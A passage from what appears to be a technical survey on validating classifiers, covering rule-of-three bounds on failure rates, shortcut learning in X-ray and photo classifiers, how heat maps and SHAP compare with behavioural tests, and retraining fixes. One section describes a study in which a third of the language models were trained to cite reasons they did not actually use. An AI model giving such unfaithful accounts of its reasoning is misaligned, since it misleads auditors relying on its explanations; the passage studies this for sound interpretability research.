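- With steps of five years, a switch between 55 and 60 could lie anywhere from 56 to 60. Testing the ages in between settles it.
- Steging and colleagues plot the average of 50 networks. If half of them switched at 55 and half at 65, the average would stay at 0.5 for ten years, although every single network had a sharp threshold.
- The threshold may move with the features that the tester holds fixed. A network that adds up points might accept a woman of 55 who has £500 but refuse her if she has £2,900. It is therefore worth repeating the plot for a few different files.

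### How much a clean run proves

Suppose a classifier passes all $n$ cases of a test. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. After 300 clean passes the failure rate is probably below 1%, and getting the bound down to 0.1% takes 3,000.

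Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* favours a formula that also covers other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

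The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but then $n$ is the size of the subgroup. If ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, only about 15 of 300 applicants are between 60 and 64, the ages at which gender matters. Even if the test finds no failures among those 15, the failure rate in that group could still be 18%.

The bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. A network that has learned every condition except age and distance fails on five or six of 2,400 type A cases. About half the time, it would pass 300 random type A cases without error. The tester would then correctly conclude that the network fails on fewer than 1% of such cases, although it ignores two of the six conditions. On type B data it fails on one case in six, so passing 300 in a row is practically impossible.

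The independence of the test cases matters just as much. The age-gender test has 40,000 cases, for which the formula gives a bound of 0.0075%, but they cover only 40 combinations of age and gender. If the other features barely affect the output, the test gives only about 40 independent results. The same problem applies to 1,000 sentences from one template.

Also, a result for one network may not hold for another trained the same way. Steging and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 2,400 type B cases. The networks averaged 74.57% on the patient-distance test, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, so two of them could easily score 62% and 87%. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that even high-level findings in AI research can depend on the random seed, and that a behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained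 on slightly different data. Testers should therefore test the exact network that people will use.

### Errors in the test

All of this assumes that the test is right. If the tester's list of conditions leaves out age and distance, a network that has learned only the other four will pass every dedicated test. Bench-Capon observed that without prior knowledge of the domain, nobody could tell that these four conditions were incomplete.

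That is a little too pessimistic if correctly decided past cases are available, because any refusal of an applicant who meets all the listed conditions shows that the list is incomplete. In type B data, a third of the refusals would show this, but in type A data only five or six in 1,200 would, few enough to dismiss as clerical errors.

The tester can also write a condition down wrongly. The welfare benefit's text allows capital "not amounting to more than £3,000", but under the formula of Steging and colleagues an applicant with exactly £3,000 is ineligible. This affects hardly anyone, but the same formula produces the labels for both training and testing, so a network that learned it exactly, including the mistake, would get a perfect score. The swapped names of unlawfulness and imputability in the tort formulas could do more damage, because a tester who relied on the names would report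 the wrong condition as missing. An easy safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen the formula work out a dozen borderline cases from the text of the law.

Past decisions are also an unreliable source of labels. Steging and colleagues note that a court may have found a violation twenty years ago in a case it would decide differently today. Officials who decide on benefits also often make mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%, and one that has learned to repeat the officials' mistakes scores higher.

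Counterfactual edits can fail by changing more than the tester intended. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied networks trained on datasets whose COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays came from different sources. They trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The edits reliably changed the classifiers' answers, but they altered the lungs, the image borders and the laterality markers (the letters that show left and right) at once, so they couldn't show which of these changes mattered.

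DeGrave and colleagues then swapped only the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Pasting anything into an image may disturb a classifier, so as a control they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the output significantly more than swapping the random patches did.

Generated cases may also have little in common with real ones. In the age-gender test, 15% of the generated applicants are children of 5, 10 or 15 with a spouse in hospital and four years of contributions. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that their generated data may not have a realistic distribution. The test can still show whether a network has learned the condition, but the score doesn't predict the error rate in practice. The network with thresholds of 45 and 50 scores 85% on the test. It would never make a mistake about age in an office where every applicant is over 65,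 but it would do much worse than 85% in one where many women in their fifties apply. To estimate the error rate for a real office, one can multiply the failure rate in each age group by that group's share of the applicants and add up the results.

Finally, two classifiers may agree on every test case and still work differently. Age thresholds of 56 and 60, for example, give the same answers if the test only uses multiples of five, but testing every age would distinguish them. No behavioural test can distinguish a network that checks for "a woman of 60 or over, or a man of 65 or over" from one that checks for "60 or over, and either a woman or at least 65", because the two rules give the same answer for everybody. The difference matters to a scientist who wants to learn from a model how a disease works, but not to an applicant.

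### A proxy that never fails

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a shortcut that they say no amount of validation can catch. Their possible example is the way a patient is positioned for an X-ray. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose positioning agrees with the diagnosis in every population that anyone can test.
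2. One model reads the disease and another reads the positioning. On all those patients, they make identical predictions.
3. A validation check compares predictions with outcomes and uses nothing else, so it gives both models the same result.
4. Testing another population doesn't help. Either the two features disagree there, and the shortcut was an ordinary one after all, or they agree and the models remain indistinguishable.

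A single patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy one would show whether the classifier relies on the disease or the positioning, but by assumption no such patient ever turns up. Oh and Jin describe two ways to get such a case. A tester can edit an image to add the disease without changing the positioning, or find a place where the correlation breaks for a known reason, such as a ward that positions every patient the same way. Both require some knowledge of the world that can't be obtained from the model or its validation record.

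The argument is valid, but its first premise is very strong. If 3,000 patients include no mismatch between positioning and disease, the true rate of mismatches could still be one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Even a few mismatches can reveal that a model relies on positioning. If they make up 1% of 2,000 test patients, the model that reads positioning scores 99% overall but gets all 20 mismatched patients wrong. Finding those 20 requires a record of each patient's positioning, which hospitals may not keep. DeGrave and colleagues found that the positioning shortcut carried over between two datasets, but this doesn't show that it would hold in every population.

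The conclusion applies to checks on collected cases, not to behavioural tests in general. DeGrave and colleagues exposed this shortcut by editing an X-ray. When they moved the collarbone region to the top border of the image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. We can find out which feature a classifier uses without a real patient whose X-ray would settle the question, because the classifier will also process an image that matches no real patient.

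Editing the proxy is also easier than editing the disease. Adding a convincing pneumonia to an X-ray requires knowing fully what pneumonia looks like, while moving the collarbone only requires knowing that its position is no reason for the diagnosis and that the edit doesn't change the lungs. Where a second X-ray is acceptable, a hospital could image the same person in two positions a minute apart. The disease can't have changed in that time, so if the classifier's output consistently differs by more than it would between two X-rays in the same position, the positioning must be the cause.

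Oh and Jin are right that somebody has to supply this knowledge, but sometimes it isn't enough. Nobody can edit a proxy they haven't thought of, and an auditor who has only a log of past decisions can't submit edited cases. Some proxies also can't change without the reason changing too. If a classifier uses the heart's outline as a sign of positioning, and the disease also alters that outline, any edit to the outline changes both the proxy and the reason.

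A correlation between the proxy and the reason that has held in every hospital so far may depend on how hospitals currently work, and a new rule about positioning patients could suddenly end it. If the proxy and the reason were certain to match in every patient, including future ones, a classifier that used the proxy would make no additional mistakes. People could still object to its use of the proxy, for instance if the proxy were a patient's ethnicity.

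## Explanations and behavioural tests applied to the same classifiers

Comparing explanations with behavioural tests requires classifiers with known faults. Most of the studies below therefore use a planted rule or shortcut and check whether an explanation would have revealed it.

### The right features, wrongly combined

Steging and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to explain the networks they had tested on Bench-Capon's welfare benefit. Bench-Capon had tried an early version of this in 1993. He fed a 1 into the output node of a trained network, ran the network backwards, and checked how far each input moved from its neutral value of 0.5. This can't work for the distance condition. Some eligible applicants live near the hospital and others far away, so distance comes out as neutral, and so does patient type.

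For SHAP, Steging and colleagues averaged the attributions over 500 type A cases and charted the 20 features with the largest averages. For LIME they read 120 separate explanations, which didn't contradict the charts. These are the SHAP results for networks with one hidden layer, next to the scores on the dedicated tests:

| Training data | Distance and patient type in the chart | Patient-distance test | Gender in the chart | Age-gender test |
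|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | Distance level with the noise, patient type missing | 50.05% | Missing | 52.14% |
| 2,400 type B cases | High | 85.77% | Low | 86.40% |
| 50,000 type A cases | High | 64.44% | Low | 60.22% |
| 50,000 type B cases | High | 97.17% | Low, but above the noise | 98.51% |

In the first row, SHAP exposed the fault, because anyone who knows that patient type matters for this benefit would notice that it is missing from the chart. SHAP also ranked most of the 12 relevant features above the 52 noise features.

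It failed in the third row. The chart gives distance and patient type high values, as it does for the nearly perfect network in the fourth row, but the third-row network scores 64.44% on a test where accepting everyone scores 50%. A rule that only adds points for the two features could reach about 75%, so this score is not evidence that the network learned the combination. The chart doesn't show how the features combine, and neither does the bar chart shared by the three classifiers.

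The gender bar is uninformative for another reason. Gender matters for so few applicants that the bar is small for a network that has learned the age condition and also for one that mostly hasn't. (If eligible women are evenly spread between 60 and 100, gender decides about 3% of type A cases.)

The explanation of a single case revealed more than the chart. The 84-year-old woman lives 74 miles from the hospital and her husband is an out-patient, so she should lose the benefit if she moved next door. Yet for the network trained on 50,000 type A cases, both LIME and SHAP gave distance and patient type little weight in her case. A reader who knew the rule could have taken this as a warning, but could also have changed her distance to 20 miles and checked the decision.

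Steging and colleagues conclude that such explanations can expose an unsound rationale but can't guarantee that a rationale is sound. Their conclusion is convincing for bar charts. Separate plots of the signed attributions for in-patients and out-patients would probably have shown more, but, as with the causal concept effect, people would have to suspect the interaction before they knew to look for it.

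### Ten random cases and a look inside

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to a model's inner workings helps to predict its decisions. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each copy learned its own decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. The researchers kept only copies that were more than 95% accurate on validation cases.

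A predictor then received ten random cases with the model's answers and had to predict the answers to 90 others. The predictor consisted of two larger language models, one that inferred a rule from the ten cases and one that applied it. Some predictors also received the output of one tool for the same ten cases. A third of the 720 models had learned to state their true reasons, a third to cite fields that they didn't use, and a third had no training in explaining themselves. The accuracies were, in per cent:

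| Additional information | Model trained without explanations | With true explanations | With false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but the rule is known to be a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

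(Relevance patching adapts relevance propagation to language models. Circuit tracing maps which internal features influence which others. In the last row, a program took a vote among decision trees that fitted the ten cases.)

The model's stated reasons helped most when they were true but were slightly worse than nothing when they were false, and an auditor usually doesn't know which is the case. Relevance patching was the most useful tool that didn't depend on those reasons being true. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing didn't reliably help.

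Relevance patching mainly helped to find the right fields, which, as with the welfare networks, was far from knowing the rule. Zhong and colleagues scored the fields named in the predicted rule with F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly included fields. For the models trained without explanations, patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. With four-field trees, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, and always guessing the more common answer could score up to 60%.

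The last row of the table shows the value of prior knowledge. The program had no access to the model's inner workings but knew that the rule was a decision tree, and it did about as well as the predictor with gradients.

Zhong and colleagues drew the ten cases at random, so the first row measures how well one can guess a rule from a few examples, not what a designed test can achieve. A four-field tree has 16 branches. If the branches are equally common, ten random cases reach 48% of them on average, compared with 74% for three fields and 94% for two. Someone who could choose the cases might instead change one field of a case at a time to see which fields matter for that case. Gradients roughly approximate the results of these edits, of which there are 100 for ten cases with ten fields each.

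This may be why relevance patching's lead was largest, about ten percentage points, when the predictor had only three cases, and shrank as the number of cases grew. As a next step, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the predictor choose its own cases.

To find out why the other tools failed, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a field was part of the rule. Across 80 of the models, this was 56% for relevance patching, 19% for gradients and at most about 2% for the others. The logit lens converts the activity of intermediate layers into predicted words, and its scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. Such tools pick up what the model represents, much of which has no effect on the decision.

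### A shortcut that the user hasn't heard of

The welfare networks and Zhong and colleagues' models had short lists of named fields, but a photograph has no such list, so a user may not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

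To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they used a counterfactual edit. They took images that the network $f$ did not assign to the class $j$, added the signal, and measured how often the network switched to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with signal}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

The study classed networks that scored above 0.85 as relying on the signal, and those that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class as normal. Its ground truth was therefore a behavioural test, and anyone who knows the signal needs only that test to tell whether a network relies on it.

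For heat maps, Adebayo and colleagues made an ideal map that marks only the planted signal. They compared it with the maps for tagged images using SSIM, a measure of image similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated SSIM values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Explainer | Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, normal network |
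|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image.)

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it. They also marked it when the network didn't, and for dogs these false alarms were about as strong as the correct detections. With plain gradients, the normal network's map was even closer to the ideal map. Guided Backprop had the highest scores in every column, as expected of a method whose maps barely depend on the network's weights. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

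A user who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. On such hand X-rays, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, except for Guided Backprop, where it was 0.75. By the rule of thumb, 0.35 is weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But two normal networks may also produce different maps, and nothing in the difference points to a tag that isn't in the image. So Adebayo and colleagues are probably right that these maps wouldn't alert anyone, although the numbers alone don't prove it.

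TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if someone tested for them as concepts, and it raised no false alarms for normal networks. It did not detect the blur even when someone tested for it. The scores for six genuine concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, did not differ significantly between normal networks and those that relied on a signal. Adebayo and colleagues also ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. If a network relied on a signal, more of the top-ranked images contained it, even when the signal was the blur. But the user had to start from an image with the signal.

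They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with shortcut, no warning | Network with shortcut, warning |
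|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the network with the shortcut, and only when given a warning. Even without a warning, the SmoothGrad and TCAV groups rated it one point lower than the normal network, so the explanations may have had some effect, but a rating of 3 would hardly stop anyone from using it. No group could add a tag to an image and see whether the prediction changed, which would have been the natural comparison.

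### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They objected that the similarity scores lack a baseline. In a simple example with drawn shapes, ideal heat maps scored 1.000 on agreement with the planted signal, but random noise scored 0.965.

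Their alternative measures whether a machine can tell from an explanation if a network relies on a shortcut:

1. Train 100 networks on images with a planted signal and 100 on clean images.
2. Compute explanations for 70 networks of each kind, and train a second classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
3. Measure its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

This accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gets 0.5. The signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The two datasets were dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (rendered objects in a coloured room):

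| Explanation | dSprites: square / stripe / noise | 3dshapes: square / stripe / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.87 / 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.72 / 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. On 3dshapes, the second classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images without the signal and outside the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues say people can't see anything suspicious in those heat maps.

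The two studies don't really contradict each other. Adebayo and colleagues found that users can't detect an unknown shortcut from these explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues found that a trained detector can find a shortcut from information users can't see. But the detector had learned from 140 networks labelled as having or not having that exact shortcut. Someone who can produce such networks already knows the shortcut and could test for it simply by adding it to an image. The result would be more useful if a detector trained on squares and stripes also recognised networks that rely on other shortcuts.

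It is also unclear whether the detector picks up a network's reliance on the signal or other effects of training on altered images. Such training may change a network in unrelated ways that might also show in the heat maps. A control with networks trained on images where the signal occurs equally often in every class would help separate the two.

### A watermark that shows up on every map

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, included such a control in a study of heat maps. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three datasets. In the confounded one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced one, half of each had it, and in the third there were no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each dataset, from five random starts for each of five ways of splitting the data, and tested all of them on all three.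 The average AUC, times 100, was:

| Trained on | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row relied on the watermark. Their AUC fell by 13.3 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class, while the networks trained on balanced images lost only 0.1. Removing the watermark lowered the first row's AUC by only 6 points, because the AUC depends on how the network ranks the images. Without watermarks, every image loses the same evidence for "dog", but in the balanced set the watermarked cats move up the ranking and the unmarked dogs move down. Testers who suspect a shortcut should therefore redistribute it across the classes, not just delete it.

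Clark and colleagues then computed heat maps for each test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average absolute attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, for all three kinds of network. This table shows the percentage of the variation in this ratio that each factor explains ($R^2$ times 100):

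| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Trained on confounded or balanced images | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| Relevance propagation (ε) | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| Relevance propagation (αβ) | 54 | 3 | 15 |

(Deconvolution is an older relative of Guided Backprop, and Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values from gradients. The two versions of relevance propagation are the one with a small constant in the denominator and the one that treats positive and negative contributions separately.)

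The networks trained on confounded images used the watermark as a shortcut, unlike those trained on balanced images, but the two groups' heat maps were nearly the same. An edge detector with no access to any network also marked the watermark.

The last column has higher values because the heat maps gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without it. Some of that importance may be faithful, because the unfamiliar watermark lowered those networks' AUC from 89.8 to 87.1 on balanced images. The networks trained on balanced images may also use the watermark legitimately, as a suppressor variable that lets them subtract it from the fur underneath. But a user who sees a bright watermark on a heat map can't distinguish these effects from a shortcut.

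Part of the effect comes from how computers store images. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding so that dark pixels had high values, the networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same, except for networks trained without watermarks, where it showed no visible shift. These methods multiply by the pixel value or by its difference from a baseline, so bright areas presumably get more attribution because their numbers are larger. Deconvolution and the αβ version of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark.

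In a second experiment, brightness was the shortcut for telling animals from vehicles. The AUC of the confounded networks dropped from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced images. Four of the five methods gave brightness more importance in brighter images, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The fifth, deconvolution, correctly responded to changes in brightness only for networks that had learned to use them.

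Clark and colleagues conclude that these attributions depend far more on visual salience than on what the model has learned. This is strong evidence against taking such maps at face value, but they tested only one type of network and used the methods' default settings. They also took absolute values, which removes the sign. The watermark should consistently push a confounded network towards "dog", while its positive and negative contributions may cancel in a balanced one, so comparing signed totals might have separated the two better.

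### A map that did find the marker

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a small experiment with a much better result. (A language model wrote most of this textbook, but the book includes the code, so readers can repeat the experiment.) Birchfield trained one network to tell cats from cars, using 300 small photographs of each. A second network was trained on the same photographs, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top left corner of every car photograph.

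The first network's accuracy was 86.5% on clean test images and 83.5% when the cars had the marker. The second scored 98.0% with the marker and 63.0% without it, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of each heat map was inside the marker's area:

| Network | Test images | Gradient saliency map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
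| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

There were no false alarms here, although a white square is highly salient. In the last row, Grad-CAM highlighted an empty corner in 92% of the images, which would surely puzzle someone who had never heard of the marker.

Several differences from the watermark experiment could explain the better result. Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or plain gradients, and they measured the average attribution over an area rather than the position of the highest point. Their watermark also predicted the class only 80% of the time, while Birchfield's marker was on every car. The choice of method can't be the whole explanation, since Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms with plain gradients. The demonstration used only one pair of networks and one very simple shortcut, so it shows that Grad-CAM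 can find an unsuspected marker, but not how often it would do so in practice.

### Confirming what a map suggests

The best-known success of heat maps was finding a watermark on photographs of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, used relevance propagation to explain an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs. On some pictures of horses, the map was brightest in the lower left corner, where a watermark named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark, which apparently nobody had noticed before.

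The watermark study makes the heat map much weaker evidence that a network relied on a tag. Clark and colleagues used relevance propagation with the same parameters as in 2019, and the method highlighted a watermark whether or not the network used it. A tag may therefore appear bright on a heat map only because it is easy to see.

But Lapuschkin and colleagues had evidence besides the map. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier became much less confident. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the classifier did use the tag, but it is now in doubt whether the method found the tag for that reason.

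Two details support the method. Lapuschkin and colleagues also explained a neural network trained on the same photographs, and its maps marked the horse and rider instead of the tag. Removing the tag hardly changed that network's output. If the tag were bright only because it stands out visually, it should have been bright on both classifiers' maps. However, the other classifier wasn't a neural network, so the maps may differ because of how the two models work.

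Lapuschkin and colleagues had a program group heat maps with similar patterns. One group showed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the edge of the image, added automatically to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, so it hardly stood out. People had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, which confirmed that the network relied on it. This is probably the best evidence that heat maps can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, though finding it required comparing many maps.

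The chest X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues took similar steps. They trained networks on one of two datasets, tested them on both, and found that the networks performed worse on the dataset they had not been trained on. They then used heat maps to find out what the networks had learned, and the maps highlighted the letters that mark left and right. Finally, they swapped these markers and compared the effect with that of random changes. If $r$ of $n$ random changes had a larger effect than the swap, the p-value was $(r+1)/(n+1)$, so they needed at least 19 random changes to reach 0.05. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked, the study examined several models that others had proposed for detecting COVID-19.

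The outside data showed a problem but not its cause. The maps suggested a cause, and the edit confirmed it.

A heat map alone doesn't establish whether a classifier uses the features it highlights. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) reports heat maps that highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also wires, tubes and annotations, which it describes as "possibly" shortcuts. Wires and letters stand out on an X-ray, so a heat map might highlight them for any network. Covering or swapping them would show whether this network uses them.

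Some shortcuts have no specific location for a heat map to highlight. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that the contrast and sharpness of chest X-rays, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can serve as shortcuts. Like the blurred background, these affect large parts of an image. A heat map for a network that relies on them may look reasonable because it marks the lungs. Changing an X-ray's contrast to test the network is easy, but only someone who already suspects contrast would think to do it.

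### What people had to know

The results depend as much on the user's prior knowledge as on the method:

| Fault | What the explanation showed | What the user had to know to recognise it | What confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare networks, 2,400 type A cases | Patient type and gender missing from the SHAP chart | Which features should matter | Dedicated tests |
| Welfare networks, 50,000 type A cases | All the relevant features except gender had high values | The full condition, to interpret single cases | Dedicated tests |
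| Hospital tag or stripes | Heat maps and TCAV responded, but heat maps also gave false alarms | The signal itself | Adding the signal |
| Blurred background | Only influential training images responded | The signal itself | Adding the blur |
| Watermark on dogs | Bright on every map | Whether the network used it | Redistributing the watermark |
| Source tag on horses | Bright on the map of the classifier that used it | That a tag is no reason to say "horse" | Cutting and pasting the tag |
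| Padding around aeroplanes | A separate group of heat maps | That padding is no reason to say "aeroplane" | Changing the padding |
| White marker on cars | Grad-CAM peaked in the corner, even when it was empty | That an empty corner is no reason to say "car" | Testing without the marker |

Explanations are most valuable in the last three rows, where the user needed only common sense about what counts as a reason. In each case, the shortcut was in a definite place, and people could see that it didn't belong to the object. In the first two rows, the user had to know the rule, because a missing or wrongly combined condition left nothing strange to notice.

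The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers used behavioural tests to establish which networks were faulty, so an explanation could at best agree with the test. The testers also usually knew the planted signal, while the people using explanations sometimes didn't. A fairer experiment would hide a shortcut from two teams, give one team explanations, let the other run any input it liked, and count the shortcuts each team found. Zhong and colleagues came closest to this design, but their predictors couldn't choose the inputs.

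## Repairing a classifier and testing it again

Once developers know that a classifier relies on a wrong reason, they can change the training data so that the reason no longer predicts the right answers, then retrain the classifier. Or they can retrain it on the same data with an added penalty that grows when an explanation of the model highlights the wrong features.

### Changing the training data

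Training favours any rule that reduces errors on the training cases. If a pneumonia classifier relies on the hospital's metal token, adding X-rays of healthy patients with the token and sick patients without it makes the token useless as a predictor. A classifier that has missed a condition needs training cases that fail only that condition, which type B data supplied for the welfare benefit. UNMASK's debiasing applies the same idea to existing cases by giving more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label.

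In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging and colleagues tried this on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had helped formalise the article as 32 factors (yes-or-no facts about a case) that determine five issues. A case counts as a violation only if all five issues hold. A program generated 5,000 training cases, half of them violations. In the rest, at least one issue failed, and usually several.

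The trained networks did well on ordinary cases but less well on the dedicated tests for issues 3 and 5, the two most complex. So Steging and colleagues generated 5,000 tailored cases, in which every case without a violation fails on exactly one issue. These are the average Matthews correlations over 100 repetitions, scaled to 100:

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained on tailored data |
|---|---|---|
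| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

If the test cases and the errors were evenly split between the two classes, the error rate would have fallen from about 3.5% to 0.8% on issue 3, and from 2.5% to 0.5% on issue 5.

The original data contained few cases that could teach the networks issues 3 and 5. Issue 1 depends on a single factor, and issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to have the right values. If each factor is true half the time, a random case has a ½ × ⅛ × ⅛, or 1 in 128, chance of passing all three issues. The verdict therefore depended on issue 3 or 5 in at most about 20 of the 2,500 cases without a violation. A network that ignored both issues would score about 99.2 on the ordinary test, just below the 99.49 that the original networks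 reached. If the tailored cases are evenly spread, 500 fail on issue 3 alone and 500 on issue 5 alone.

Tailoring the training data slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test cases for the welfare benefit. Here it raised that accuracy, even though the ordinary test cases resemble the original training data more than the tailored data.

### Small, inconsistent and incomplete data

Real legal datasets are rarely large and clean, so Steging and colleagues repeated the comparison under three kinds of difficulty. They always tested on complete and correct cases.

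- **Small data.** With 10 to 40,000 training cases, the tailored networks did better at every size, and the gap was largest for small datasets. More data also improved the rationale of both kinds of network.
- **Inconsistent data.** Here the program flipped a share of all the factors and left the verdicts unchanged. The tailored networks did better on the ordinary test up to about 30% flipped factors, and on the dedicated tests up to about 40%. Near 50%, both kinds of network were no better than chance.
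- **Incomplete data.** The program replaced a share of the factors with 0.5, meaning "unknown". The tailored networks did better at every level until all the facts were missing.

Flipping 30% of the factors puts about ten wrong facts into each case, so the advantage holds for any plausible amount of error of this kind. But when courts change their interpretation of the law, the verdicts in old cases become outdated while the facts stay correct. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that flipping the verdicts might be more realistic. The experiment with missing facts also doesn't show how well a network decides an incomplete case, because every test case was complete.

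Generating tailored cases requires the full rule, and Steging and colleagues point out that anyone who has the rule would do better to apply it directly than to train a network. The result is more useful as a guide for domains where people know only part of the rationale. A hospital, for example, can't generate X-rays from a rule, but it can collect ones that show the token without the disease or the disease without the token.

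### Penalising the explanation

The second repair goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. Its general form, now called explanation-guided training, is

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. Ross and colleagues used the input gradient as the explanation. Someone first marks the irrelevant features: $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should not matter for training case $n$, and 0 otherwise. With $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the loss is

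$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Bigl( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

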